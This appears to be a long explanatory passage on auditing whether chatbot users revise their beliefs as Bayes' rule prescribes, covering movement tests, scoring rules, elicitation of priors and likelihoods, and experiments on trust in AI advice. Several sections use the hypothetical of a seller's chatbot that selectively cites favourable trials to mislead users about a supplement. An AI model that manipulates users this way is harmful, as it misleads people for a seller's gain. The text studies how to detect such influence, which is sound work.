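Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who make specific errors and counted how often the test caught them at the usual 5% significance level. Each simulated person starts at 50% and receives 100 signals, each of which points to the truth 75% of the time. The errors change how much weight the person gives to the evidence or to their earlier belief, by raising the likelihood ratio or the earlier odds to a power. For example, a power of 1.2 on the evidence turns a likelihood ratio of 3 into about 3.7.

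| Error | 10 records | 30 records | 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little weight on evidence (power 0.85) | 13% | 25% | 63% |
| Too much weight on evidence (power 1.2) | 10% | 23% | 62% |
| Too little weight on earlier belief (power 0.95) | 9% | 25% | 70% |
| Too much weight on earlier belief (power 1.2) | 38% | 76% | 100% |
| Correct updating from a wrong prior (60%) | 5% | 5% | 6% |

These errors are modest, and larger ones are easier to detect. The rival tests they tried, which look for drift or for a link between one change and the next, did worse on the first four errors. But with 100 records, the simple drift test detected the wrong prior 52% of the time, while the movement test hardly ever did.

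With few records, the test can also reject correct updating too often. When each signal pointed to the truth 95% of the time, it did so in 35% of samples of 10 records, instead of the intended 5%. Augenblick and Rabin therefore advise using it only when total movement across all records is at least 3, equivalent to 75 changes of 20 percentage points each.

### Tests based on choices

Auditors often see what people did but not what they believed. If they know how much the person valued each outcome, they can identify some sequences of choices that are inconsistent with Bayes' rule, whatever information the person had.

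de Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, begin with a company that can invest in a project in two rounds. Each round costs 1, and the project pays 4 if conditions turn out to be good and the company has invested twice.

| Conditions | Don't invest | Invest, then pull back | Invest twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Bad | 0 | −1 | −2 |

A company that invests and then pulls back loses 1 whatever happens, so it would have done better not to invest. De Oliveira and Lamba call this sequence of actions "apparently dominated" because another sequence does strictly better in every state of the world. Every sequence that no information can explain is apparently dominated, but the reverse is false, since the company may have received good news before the first round and bad news before the second.

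Their exact criterion, true domination, accounts for what the person knew when they acted. A sequence fails if some other rule of conduct would improve on it in every state without making any other sequence worse. The rule can't depend on choices the person hasn't made yet. This excludes "don't invest if you are going to pull back", because the company doesn't yet know that it will pull back. The rule "never invest" is feasible, but it gives up a profit of 2 whenever conditions are good and the company would have carried on. So investing and then pulling back passes.

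Other sequences can be ruled out whatever the evidence. Suppose a firm must choose between two technologies, the right one is worth 5 and the wrong one 3, and waiting a period multiplies the payoff by d. A firm that chooses immediately by tossing a coin gets 4 on average whichever technology is right, while a firm that waits gets at most 5 × d. If d is below 0.8, no information could make waiting sensible.

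A single sequence of actions is little evidence of how someone revises their beliefs. De Oliveira and Lamba point out that people whose beliefs drift, in violation of Bayes plausibility, could justify the same sequences as a Bayesian, as long as they agree with the Bayesian about which states are impossible.

Records from many people are more informative. If a share f of the companies that invest in the first round later pull back, each of them loses 1 and each of the others gains at most 2. Investing is worthwhile on average only if 2 × (1 − f) is at least f, which requires f to be at most two-thirds. The same limit applies to buyers of a supplement if the first and second packs cost 1 each and a supplement that works is worth 4 to someone who takes both. If 90% of the people a chatbot persuades to buy the first pack never buy the second, either they were too optimistic when they bought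 the first or the auditor has misjudged what they wanted.

*Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat, Liu and Zhou, 2025; first posted in 2024) studies the case where the analyst sees only how often a person takes each action, not what was true each time. For example, the analyst may know how often a judge grants or denies bail, but not which defendants went on to reoffend. The paper shows which combinations of prior and preferences could produce those frequencies, given some information the person might have had.

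The reasoning behind the p/q limit also applies to choices between two actions. Suppose a judge denies bail whenever she thinks reoffending is at least 50% likely, and she denies it in 60% of cases. Her beliefs lie between 50% and 100% in those cases and between 0% and 50% in the others. Her prior is the average of these beliefs, so it must lie between 30% and 80%. If she believes that only 20% of defendants reoffend, no information can explain her decisions.

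However, the analyst needs some basis for setting the cutoff. Doval and colleagues point out that if the analyst may choose both the prior and the preferences, the question becomes trivial, because some combination of the two always makes the person indifferent between all the actions they took. A purchase is ambiguous in the same way, since someone who buys a cheap supplement may think it is 70% likely to work, or 10% likely and worth a try.

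### What a failed test means

Every test based on average beliefs is a joint test of Bayes' rule and accurate expectations, so a failure may come from either. If expectations can be inaccurate, Molavi's weaker condition applies, but it rules out nothing for a true-or-false claim whose prior is neither 0 nor 1.

The seller's chatbot always cites a favourable trial, but its users think it would have admitted to finding none. Their belief that the supplement works rises from 30% to 70% whether or not it does, so Bayes plausibility fails even though they apply Bayes' rule correctly. A check on influence should catch this case, because the users were misled. But the same result would appear if the chatbot were honest and users overreacted to its evidence, or if they had based their expectations on an advertisement for a better chatbot. To tell which happened, an auditor must find out what users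 expected.

Passing is weak evidence too. A user who ignores every message passes, since their belief doesn't move and their uncertainty doesn't fall. Augenblick and Rabin regard this as reasonable, because a person can miss a signal without reasoning badly. But a chatbot could omit a whole body of research, both favourable and unfavourable, and its users would still pass.

### Many users and one true claim

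Bayes plausibility averages beliefs over both what might be true and the messages people might receive. If a thousand people ask about the same supplement, it either works or it doesn't, so their average belief no longer has to stay at 30%.

Suppose a thousand users each give a supplement a 30% chance of working, and correctly expect a chatbot to cite a trial 49% of the time if the supplement works and 9% of the time if it doesn't. Each user's belief should rise to 70% if the chatbot cites a trial and fall to 19% if it doesn't. If the supplement works, their average belief rises to 0.49 × 70% + 0.51 × 19% = 44%. If it doesn't work, the average falls to about 24%. The expected average stays at 30% only when taken over both cases, with weights of 30% and 70%. An average rise of 14 points is therefore what good evidence about a true claim should produce.

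The p/q limit also fails for a single claim. Suppose a chatbot always cites a trial when a supplement works and does so 18% of the time when it doesn't. Every user who asks about a supplement that works will correctly move from 30% to 70%. A dishonest chatbot that cites a trial whether or not the supplement works would produce the same record for that supplement. The two would differ only on supplements that don't work, where the honest chatbot would usually lower people's confidence and the dishonest one would raise it just as much.

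An auditor therefore needs many claims, some true and some false, in about the proportions that people's priors imply. If the developer supplies the claims and picks only true ones, average belief should rise and the auditor would learn nothing from the rise. Adding users doesn't help much, because a thousand people asking about one claim provide only one draw of whether it is true. Augenblick and Rabin allowed for this in their analysis of the volunteers' forecasts by treating forecasts about the same event as related.

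### Single conversations

These tests rarely settle anything about one user. Someone who reasons correctly can have up to a 43% chance of moving from 30% to 70% confidence in a claim, so an auditor has no grounds to object to that shift.

Augenblick and Rabin calculated how much movement one record can contain before it becomes suspicious. For someone who starts at 50% and eventually learns the truth, expected total movement is 0.25, the initial uncertainty. Because movement can't be negative, it can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time without raising the average above 0.25. A more elaborate proof lowers this threshold to about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests that the true threshold is near 1.31. Reaching even 1.31 would take about ten swings of 36 percentage points each. Participants in the study by Shen and colleagues exchanged only 5 to 10 turns with a chatbot, so hardly any could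 have reached it.

There is no threshold below which a person's beliefs have moved too little to be Bayesian. If a single blunder would lose a politician an election, a careful observer's confidence that he will win rises slightly each day he doesn't make one. A user whose confidence in a chatbot's claim rises by half a point per message until they are certain leaves the same kind of record, and an auditor can't tell from that record alone whether the user was learning or being worn down.

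Very large jumps are the exception. Accurate Bayesians who start at 2% reach 95% at most 2.1% of the time, so observing that jump is enough to reject, at the usual 5% level, the hypothesis that the person followed Bayes' rule with accurate expectations. This works only if the auditor picked the conversation before seeing how it ended. Among a million conversations that start at 2%, as many as 21,000 could end at 95% even if nobody reasoned badly or was misled.

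## Measuring a person's prior

Every check described so far needs the person's starting belief, which auditors usually get by asking. The auditor shows someone a claim, such as "this supplement improves sleep", with a slider from 0 to 100, and treats the answer as the prior. This is easier than measuring a likelihood, because people only have to report their own opinion. But they may answer carelessly or slant their answers, and for some claims a single number leaves out much of the prior.

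### Paying for accurate answers

Economists encourage careful answers by paying for accuracy. A scoring rule sets the payment according to the person's report and whether the claim turns out to be true. If q is the reported probability, the quadratic scoring rule pays these shares of a maximum prize:

share paid if the claim is true = 1 − (1 − q)²

share paid if the claim is false = 1 − q²

Someone who reports 30% gets 51% of the prize if the claim is true and 91% if it is false. Suppose their real belief is p. The average share they can expect is

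p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when q equals p, so reporting honestly is best. On average, a misreport costs a share of the prize equal to the square of the error, so being off by 10 percentage points costs 1% of the prize.

This argument assumes people are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average payment. Suppose the prize is $8 and someone's real belief is 30%. An honest report pays $4.08 or $7.28, which averages $6.32, while reporting 50% pays $6 for certain. A cautious person may accept a lower average to narrow the gap between the two payments. For example, someone who values money by its square root does best by reporting about 35%.

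The binarized scoring rule, which Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui published in 2013, removes this problem by using the same two formulas to set the probability of winning a fixed $8 prize. Since the only outcomes are $8 and nothing, anyone who prefers $8 wants the highest chance of winning it, whatever they think of risk. That chance is highest when q equals p. To run the rule, an experimenter can draw two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person wins if the claim is true and their report is above the smaller number, or if the claim is false and their report is below the larger one.

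Both rules require someone to find out whether the claim is true. That is easy for a laboratory game, but finding out whether a supplement works could take years, and few users will think hard about where to set a slider for a payment that far away.

### How people respond to the incentives

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether the binarized rule gets people to report accurately. They told participants the probabilities, so the correct reports were known. For instance, students at the University of Pittsburgh learned that a red urn had a 2-in-10 chance of being the one in play, and then stated the probability that it was the red urn. The correct answer was 20%. Each student did this in ten rounds for a possible $8 prize, and every group was told that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning. The groups,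 of about 60 students each, differed in what else they knew about the payment.

| What students knew about the payment | Wrong reports, all priors | Wrong reports, priors other than 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The exact chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator that combined the chances | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A verbal description of the rule | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy gives the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% |

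The incentives made the answers worse. Wrong reports in the first group were off by about 17 points on average and tended to err towards 50%. Only 15% of that group gave the correct prior in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of the group that knew least. Another group began with no figures but saw their chances of winning after each round, and their rate of wrong reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

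People seem to hedge because it lowers their chance of winning only slightly if they are right and raises it much more if they are wrong. Someone who is 99% sure of red and reports 89% lowers their chance of winning from 99.99% to 98.79% if the urn is red, and raises it from 2% to 21% if the urn is blue. Several students explained afterwards that reporting 50% guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize. Danz and colleagues also had 162 people choose directly among the same pairs of chances, without asking about their beliefs. Most failed to pick the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. When red had a 20% chance, half of them chose a pair that corresponded to a belief closer to 50%.

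A pull towards 50% can hide real differences between people. The researchers used 142 students to repeat a well-known study of men's and women's willingness to compete. When participants didn't know the exact incentives, men rated their chance of winning a tournament 15 points higher than equally good women did. When participants knew the incentives, the gap was 4 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

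Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson's later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), concludes that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs share this failing. One response is to tell people that accuracy pays but leave out the figures. This worked best in the experiment, although the researchers are uneasy about incentives that work only when people don't understand them. They also suggest asking coarser questions, such as whether a belief lies in a given range, so that a wrong answer costs more. But coarser answers make influence harder to check. If an auditor knows only that the supplement user's initial belief was between 20% and 40%, the likelihood ratio needed to reach 70% could be anything from 3.5 to 9.3.

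### When the person has a stake in the answer

Even a person who fully understands the binarized rule may have a reason to misreport if the prize is worth more to them when the claim is true than when it is false, or the reverse. The rule assumes that the prize is worth the same in both cases. Economists call utility state-dependent when the value of money depends on which state of the world is real. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2012) argues that elicited probabilities can depend on what the person values beyond the payments for answering.

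Suppose someone with insomnia thinks the supplement has a 30% chance of working. If it fails, they will have to pay for a sleep clinic, so an extra $8 would then be worth twice as much to them. They have good reason to tilt their report towards failure. With v as the value of the prize in each case, the report that serves them best satisfies

reported odds = true odds × (v if the claim is true / v if it is false)

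If a person's true odds on an event are 3/7, or 30%, but their stake in the outcome makes payoffs worth half as much to them when the event happens, their reported odds will be 3/14, or about 18%. A second person who believes about 18% and has no stake will give the same report. More bets would not tell the two people apart, because doubling how much someone cares about every payoff in one state changes their choices exactly as doubling the odds of that state would. Bets determine only the product of belief and value, much as a posterior determines only the product of the prior odds and the likelihood ratio.

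The error does less harm than this suggests if the stake stays the same. If the chatbot moves the insomniac's real belief from 30% to 70%, their reports go from 18% to 54%. Both reports imply odds half as large as the true ones, so their ratio is still the correct likelihood ratio of 5.4. The estimate goes wrong when the conversation changes the stake. For example, a chatbot might give a user no reason to revise their 30% belief but talk them into investing in the supplement company. Extra money is now worth less to them if the supplement works, because they would already be richer. If it is worth half as much, their report falls from 30% to 18%, and an auditor would conclude that the chatbot had made them more sceptical.

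An unpaid question avoids this problem because the answer doesn't affect what the person earns. But people have less reason to answer carefully, and Danz and colleagues cite several experiments in which paid questions drew better answers than unpaid ones.

### How much evidence a prior is worth

A single probability fully describes a person's prior about a claim that is either true or false. But many beliefs are about how often something happens, such as how often a chatbot answers correctly. The prior is then a probability distribution over possible rates, and the number the person reports is only its average.

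A common model treats such a prior as an imagined record of past observations. Let p be the share of successes in that record and S its length, which measures how strong the prior is. After c real successes and f real failures, Bayes' rule gives

new probability = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

Suppose two people both give a chatbot a 50% chance of answering the next question correctly, but one person's prior is equivalent to 2 past observations and the other's to 200. After one correct answer, the first should move to 67% and the second to about 50.2%. After ten correct answers in a row, they should be at 92% and 52%. An auditor who recorded only "50%" could not tell whether a jump to 67% after one correct answer was right or far too large.

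Researchers can estimate S by asking about hypothetical evidence. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked people to imagine that an AI's next answer was correct, then estimate the chance that the answer after it would be correct. They also asked for this estimate supposing the next answer was incorrect. If someone follows the formula, the two estimates differ by 1/(S + 1), whatever p is, so estimates of 67% and 33% imply a strength S of 2.

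The method works poorly for people with strong priors. If the prior's strength S is 200, the replies should differ by half a point, but the slider records only whole points. A gap of two points implies a strength of 49, a gap of one point implies 99, and identical replies imply an infinitely strong prior.

Using these replies to judge a person's updating is also somewhat circular. Someone who overreacts to evidence, and expects to, will give replies that are far apart, and the overreaction will show up in the formula as a weak prior. Their real updates will then match the prescribed ones, so the comparison tests only whether people update as they said they would.

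### Two studies of beliefs about an AI's accuracy

In the experiment, 240 American adults worked with a simulated assistant on three tasks of ten questions each. Biswas and colleagues scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. After each question, participants saw the correct answer and reported how likely they thought the assistant was to get the next one right. The researchers then compared each change in belief with the change the formula prescribed.

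Each participant answered the hypothetical questions before each task, giving 720 sets of answers. Many were unusable, for example because someone expected to trust the AI less after a correct answer. Before collecting data, the researchers had planned several ways to handle these. They could apply a strict or a lenient standard, or fill some of the gaps with an assumed strength of 5, 10 or 20. The last column gives the ratio of the size of people's updates to the size Bayes' rule prescribes, so 1 would be a match.

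| Treatment of the hypothetical answers | Sets of answers included | Size of updates |
|---|---|---|
| Strict standard | 343 | 0.52 |
| Lenient standard | 567 | 0.47 |
| Gaps filled with strength 5 | 656 | 0.47 |
| Gaps filled with strength 10 | 656 | 0.49 |
| Gaps filled with strength 20 | 656 | 0.49 |

Of the 720 sets, 377 failed the strict standard, and 153 failed even the lenient one. When the researchers filled gaps with a strength of 10, they used people's own answers for 440 sets and the assumed value for 216. They left out the remaining 64 because they had capped the number of replacements.

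People moved about half as far as the formula prescribed whichever rule was used, so the main conclusion hardly depended on that choice. This supports the average result, though the assumed strength affected only a third of the sets in the last three rows. We can conclude little from it about individuals. Someone who starts at 50% and sees one correct answer should go to 58% with a strength of 5, to 55% with a strength of 10 and to 52% with a strength of 20. So whether a person who went to 55% was too cautious, exactly right or too eager depends on the strength the auditor assumed.

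The experiment also suggests that people carry priors from one task to the next. Participants who ended a task 10 points more confident in the AI started the next one about 3 points more confident, although the tasks had little in common. Some of this difference may arise only because trusting people give higher numbers throughout. When Biswas and colleagues compared each participant's answers only with that participant's other answers, the difference shrank to less than half a point and was no longer statistically significant.

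In August 2026, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalyzed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that "half as far" described few actual updates. Participants left their reported belief unchanged after 67.3% of questions. When they did change it, the size of the update was 0.95, close to the full Bayesian step. The researchers warn that this doesn't show that the people who moved were good Bayesians, because selecting the reports that changed excludes those that should have changed and didn't.

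They also fitted 18 models to each participant's ten reports on a task, under each of the five treatments of the hypothetical answers. "No change at all" was the most common best fit under every treatment, with 26.5% of cases under the strict standard, 30.9% under the lenient one, and 34.0% at each assumed strength (5, 10 and 20). Changing the assumed strength only slightly altered how often the next two models fitted best, and didn't change their order.

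People may give the same report even after their belief has changed. A model in which people update by a weighted version of Bayes' rule and then round their answers predicted that 67.2% of reports would stay the same, compared with 66.7% in the data used for the comparison. Ten answers are also too few to identify how someone updates. In simulations, the researchers' method correctly identified 60% of the simulated people who never updated, but only 4% of those who updated and rounded.

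### How reporting errors spread

Small errors in a prior matter most near 0% and 100%, because they change the odds by a larger factor there. Suppose someone's real prior is 1%, they report 2%, and they end at 50%. The real likelihood ratio is 99, but an auditor who uses the reported prior calculates 49. The table shows the effect of the same one-point error elsewhere on the scale.

| Real prior | Reported prior | Calculated ratio as a share of the real one |
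|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 96% |
| 30% | 31% | 95% |
| 10% | 11% | 90% |
| 1% | 2% | 49% |

The error matters just as much when the auditor has a correct likelihood ratio from another source. With a ratio of 99, the person who began at 1% correctly updates to 50%. But the auditor, using the reported prior of 2%, expects 67%, so the person seems to have updated 17 points too little.

In the middle of the scale, ordinary carelessness in reporting probabilities is enough to cause problems. If both of the supplement user's reports could be off by 5 points, a move from 30% to 70% is consistent with any likelihood ratio from about 3.4 to 9. Even if the auditor knows that the ratio is 5.4, a 5-point error in the prior shifts the prescribed posterior by about 5 points. If a specification lets users stray at most 5 points from the Bayesian answer, that shift would use up the entire margin.

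Unlike random errors, the pull towards 50% does not average out over many people. Danz and colleagues estimated that reports of a 20% or 80% prior moved about 29% of the way to 50%. Someone who went from 20% to 80% would then report going from about 29% to 71%, and the calculated likelihood ratio would be about 6 instead of 16. If a chatbot had moved people this far with weak evidence, its influence would look much smaller than it was.

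### Whether asking changes the answer

Measuring a person's prior may change how they behave in the conversation that follows. Someone who has just set a slider to 30% might defend that number, or repeat it afterwards out of habit, in which case the check would understate the chatbot's influence. The question might also make them think harder about the topic and argue back. The hypothetical questions that measure prior strength add another risk because they ask people to rehearse their reaction to evidence before they see any.

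The experiments on AI and belief described here can't settle this, because they asked all participants for a prior. Shen and colleagues, who studied chatbots with hidden incentives, had everyone rate a statement before the conversation, and Biswas and colleagues asked everyone about the AI's accuracy before each task. In the reanalysis, about 37% of reports changed after each of the first three questions in a task, and 29–33% after later ones, which may be an effect of repeated asking. Biswas and colleagues mention tiredness and a growing tendency to give the easiest answer as possible reasons, but people who had already learned how accurate the AI was would also have had less reason to change their reports.

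An auditor could test whether asking people for a prior changes their later beliefs by asking a random half of users and comparing the two halves' average beliefs after the conversation. If the averages differ, the question itself has influenced people. If they match, the auditor knows only that the average effect is small, since the question could make some people more stubborn and others more open.

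## Measuring how a person reads a message

An auditor also needs the person's likelihood, which is harder to obtain than the prior. Most people have some opinion about whether a supplement works, but few have thought about how often a chatbot would praise one that doesn't. The likelihood also covers messages that were never sent. Researchers can ask people for their likelihoods, ask them to predict their own future beliefs, or tell them how the messages are generated, which depends on people believing the explanation.

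### Asking for the likelihood

Before the conversation, an auditor could ask the supplement user how likely the chatbot is to cite a favourable trial if the supplement works, and how likely if it doesn't. Answers of 49% and 9% give a likelihood ratio of 5.4, which justifies a move from 30% to 70% in the user's belief that the supplement works.

The auditor has to ask these questions before the user reads the message, because a user who has already moved to 70% can supply whatever numbers make the move look sensible. But then the auditor must guess what the chatbot will write. Suppose it cites a twelve-person trial funded by the manufacturer. The user might have put the chance of such a trial turning up at 20% if the supplement works and 15% if it doesn't, which justifies a move to only 36%. Both pairs of answers can be honest, and the verdict depends on how specifically the auditor described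 the message.

Small errors also matter more here than in a prior. If each answer could be off by 5 points, the ratio could be anywhere from 3.1 (44/14) to 13.5 (54/4), and the prescribed posterior would be between 57% and 85%. Scoring rules offer limited help, because the supplement either works or it doesn't, so only one of the two answers can be compared with what happened.

Seth Hill's *Learning Together Slowly* (2017) set out to measure every input to Bayes' rule for beliefs about political facts. On average, people's beliefs moved about 73% as far as the rule prescribes. People learned about as much as they should from information that agreed with their prior beliefs, and less from information that didn't.

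That last result looks like motivated reasoning, in which people resist conclusions they dislike. James Druckman and Mary McGrath, reviewing research on climate change in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* (2019), argue that such patterns fit equally well with people trying to form accurate beliefs but disagreeing about which evidence is credible. Someone who distrusts climate scientists gives their reports a likelihood ratio near 1, so under Bayes' rule the reports barely change that person's beliefs.

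Asking about credibility doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because the judgement of credibility may be motivated too. A user who owns shares in the supplement company might find favourable trials careful and unfavourable ones sloppy. Asked for likelihoods, this user might give a ratio of 5.4 for a favourable trial and 0.9 for an unfavourable one, then update exactly as those ratios require. The user would pass the check even though the ratios are biased. An auditor could have people rate a study's methods before they learn its result, but in conversation people usually learn the source and the conclusion together.

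### Asking for a forecast

People can also reveal what they expect without describing any messages. Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, study someone who has a rule for turning each message into a posterior and who forecasts, before any message comes, how likely each posterior is. They prove that the rule and the forecast together determine a single information structure, if any structure fits both. The rule alone usually fits many structures.

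The construction is simple for a true-or-false claim. Suppose the supplement user starts at 30% and forecasts a 21% chance of ending at 70% and a 79% chance of ending at about 19%. The message that leads to 70% must then have these probabilities:

if the claim is true = 0.21 × 0.7 / 0.3 = 49%

if the claim is false = 0.21 × 0.3 / 0.7 = 9%

These are the trusting user's numbers, recovered without a single question about trials.

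An information structure that fits both the person's forecast and their posteriors exists only under two conditions. The forecast must average to the prior, and the posteriors the person anticipated must be exactly those that can arise. These conditions exclude some people who could not be excluded using only their beliefs before and after a message. Suppose the chatbot cites a trial 21% of the time, and a user overreacts to it, ending at 80% instead of 70%. Without a trial, the user ends at 19%. Shmaya and Yariv's condition accepts these beliefs, since one lies above the prior and the other below it. If the user's forecast is also recorded, whether the beliefs are accepted depends on what the user expected.

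| Forecast (the rest of the probability is on 19%) | Average of the forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21% chance of ending at 80% | 32% | Fails, because the average is not 30% |
| 21% chance of ending at 70% | 30% | Fails, because the user didn't anticipate 80% |
| 17.5% chance of ending at 80% | 30% | Passes |

The users in the first two rows both overreact, but only the first knows it. The user in the third row behaves like someone who applies Bayes' rule but thinks favourable trials are rarer than they are, believing there is a 47% chance of hearing about one if the supplement works and a 5% chance if it doesn't. People who foresee being manipulated also fail the forecast condition. For example, someone at 30% who expects flattery to move them to 70% whether or not the claim is true has an average forecast of 70%, rather than their current 30%.

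Forecasts would also expose the seller's chatbot that always cites a trial. Its users might predict a 43% chance of ending at 70% and a 57% chance of ending at zero, which averages 30%, but nobody ever ends at zero. Molavi's condition accepts these users as Bayesians with a wrong model, because it allows for messages that never arrive. Bohren and Hauser's condition rejects them. An auditor could also learn from the forecast of zero that these users wrongly expected the chatbot to sometimes admit it had found no trial.

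Each conversation produces only one posterior, so an auditor needs many conversations to learn which predicted beliefs never occur. The auditor can test the averaging condition on one person, but can do so before the chatbot has written anything, so the test alone provides no evidence about the chatbot.

People may also be poor at forecasting their own beliefs. Bohren and Hauser cite an experiment by Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann in which participants drew unbiased conclusions from their past behaviour but underestimated how much they would learn in future. Such people could end up with beliefs they hadn't anticipated even if nobody had tried to influence them. In *The inference-forecast gap in belief updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2026) found that participants underreacted to signals when inferring the underlying state but overreacted to the same signals when forecasting outcomes,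 largely because they used different shortcuts for the two tasks. The participants weren't forecasting their own beliefs, but the result is a reason not to assume that people forecast their beliefs with the same reasoning they later use to revise them.

### Telling people how the messages arise

Laboratory researchers usually avoid the problem by telling participants the prior and the likelihoods. In the urn experiments that economists have run since David Grether's work in 1980, the researcher describes two urns, picks one with a known probability, draws a ball from it and asks how likely it is that the ball came from the first urn. If the first urn is 80% red and the second is 20% red, a red ball has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of the first urn, so someone who began at 30% for that urn should move to 63%.

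With the ratio stated, researchers can measure departures from Bayes' rule. Grether's rule raises both inputs to a power, as Augenblick and Rabin did in their simulations:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^a × (prior odds)^b

Bayes' rule is the case where a and b both equal 1. If someone moves from 30% to only 44% after the red ball, and b is 1, then a is about 0.45.

But perhaps this person gave full weight to the evidence and didn't believe the description of the urns. Noor and Yang (2026) model this possibility in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*. They describe Bayesian updating by a short list of properties. Under one of these, homogeneity, the posterior depends on the ratio of a message's two probabilities, not on how rare the message is. They prove that someone who may violate homogeneity but has all the other properties applies Bayes' rule to a mixture, with weight t on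 the stated structure and 1 − t on an alternative theory of where messages come from.

A person might half trust the description and give the remaining weight to a theory that the ball's colour reveals nothing, with a 50% chance of red from either urn. For them, the chance of red is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 for the first urn and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35 for the second. Their likelihood ratio is therefore 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, which raises their belief in the first urn from 30% to 44%. Grether's rule with a = 0.45 also gives 44%.

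The two explanations make different predictions when the message becomes rarer. Suppose, as in Noor and Yang's example, that someone asks you for money. A relative asks two-thirds of the time when they need it and one-third of the time when they don't, while an acquaintance asks 0.02% and 0.01% of the time. Both requests have a likelihood ratio of 2, but most people would suspect that the acquaintance's message is a scam. Similarly, a person who half trusts the urns would become more suspicious of a red draw if the experimenter added other colours and made red less common in both.

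| Stated chance of red, first urn / second urn | Stated ratio | Ratio at half trust | Belief after red, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 4 | 1.86 | 44% |
| 40% / 10% | 4 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 8% / 2% | 4 | 1.12 | 32% |

In every row, someone who fully trusts the description moves to 63% and someone who follows Grether's rule moves to 44%. Noor and Yang compare several well-known non-Bayesian rules and find that all of them preserve homogeneity, so those rules can't reproduce answers that vary down the last column, which are a sign of distrust.

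Knowing that someone distrusts the source doesn't tell an auditor what they suspect. A user might think there is a one-third probability that the chatbot belongs to a seller and sends the favourable message regardless of the truth. After a favourable message with stated chances of 80% and 20%, this user applies a ratio of 1.86 and ends at 44%, the same as the person who suspects a meaningless source. An auditor who saw only their responses to this message couldn't tell them apart. An unfavourable message would distinguish them, because a seller's chatbot would never send one. The person who suspects a seller therefore doesn't discount it and falls from 30% to 10%, while the person who suspects a meaningless source falls to 19%.

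Distrust can also reproduce the pattern that people attribute to motivated reasoning. Suppose two people each think the 80/20 source is equally likely to be working or meaningless, and one starts with a belief of 90% and the other with 10%. An unfavourable message surprises the first person, who expected it 26% of the time from a working source and 50% of the time from a meaningless one. Their trust in the source falls from 50% to 34%, so they discount the message. After a favourable message, their trust rises to 60%. If the source really is as accurate as stated, the first person's belief averages 91.4% after one message and the second's averages 8.6%, so they move slightly apart even though neither wants a particular answer to be true.

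The theory assumes that a person's trust and alternative theory stay the same whatever structure the researcher states. Noor and Yang point out that people may instead judge a source by what it claims about itself, so a chatbot that advertised near-perfect accuracy might be trusted less. People may also rely on one theory instead of mixing them. In *Weighting Competing Models*, Aina and Schneider (2025) gave participants competing accounts of how the data arose, and the most common response was to put full weight on the account that fitted the data best. Someone with a 30% belief who chose this way between the 80/20 source and the meaningless one would ignore every favourable message, because a meaningless source is more likely to send it. They would accept every unfavourable message in full, so their belief could only stay the same or fall.

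Complete trust may be rare even in the laboratory. Noor and Yang cite a 2026 working paper by Hu, *Confidence in Inference*, which compares people's beliefs after series of signals of different lengths. Someone who doubts the source keeps learning about it as signals arrive, so identical signals can change their beliefs by different amounts. At half trust, one red ball multiplies the odds by 1.86, but a second multiplies them by only about 1.65. According to Noor and Yang, 95% of Hu's subjects behaved as though they weren't completely confident in the structure. Any doubt counts, however small, so the figure doesn't measure how large their doubts were, and it could also include trusting people who answered carelessly.

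### Recommendations from an AI of unknown reliability

Outside the laboratory, people mostly get advice without being told how reliable it is. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied this case in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (a DGP, or data-generating process, is another name for an information structure). They showed 377 American adults 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. Participants then received the message "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21" from an "AI Assistant" and could revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs.

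Half the participants learned nothing about the assistant's accuracy, while the others learned that it was right about 76% of the time. With every recommendation, this second group also saw that the assistant was right for 83% of people over 21 and 70% of people under 21. These rates imply a likelihood ratio of about 2.75 for "Over 21" and 0.25 for "Under 21".

The statement raised participants' later estimates of the assistant's accuracy after an "Over 21" recommendation from 65% to 71%, but the two groups updated in much the same way. In their combined answers, people hardly changed their beliefs when the recommendation confirmed an extreme belief, changed them a lot when it contradicted one, and changed them by less when they had started nearer the middle. The table compares the average changes with what Bayes' rule would prescribe for someone who accepted the success rates. The figures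 for the middle rows use the midpoint of a ten-point range.

| Belief that the person is over 21 | Recommendation | Average belief afterwards | Bayes' rule with the stated rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 32% | 7% |
| 45% | Over 21 | 53% | 69% |
| 55% | Under 21 | 47% | 23% |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 78% | 91% |

So people moved too far at the extremes and not far enough in the middle, and no single likelihood ratio can fit both.

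Even a participant who believed the success rates couldn't just multiply their odds by 2.75, because the assistant saw the same photograph. Grey hair, for example, may be the reason for the recommendation, but it has already raised the participant's belief that the person is over 21. The correct ratio compares how often the assistant recommends "Over 21" among people in each age group who look like this one, and nobody told the participants those rates. Kovach and colleagues note that if these conditional rates are unrestricted, almost any change in belief fits Bayes' rule again. Likewise, if the supplement user had already read the trial the chatbot cites, the citation should barely change their belief, however reliable the chatbot is.

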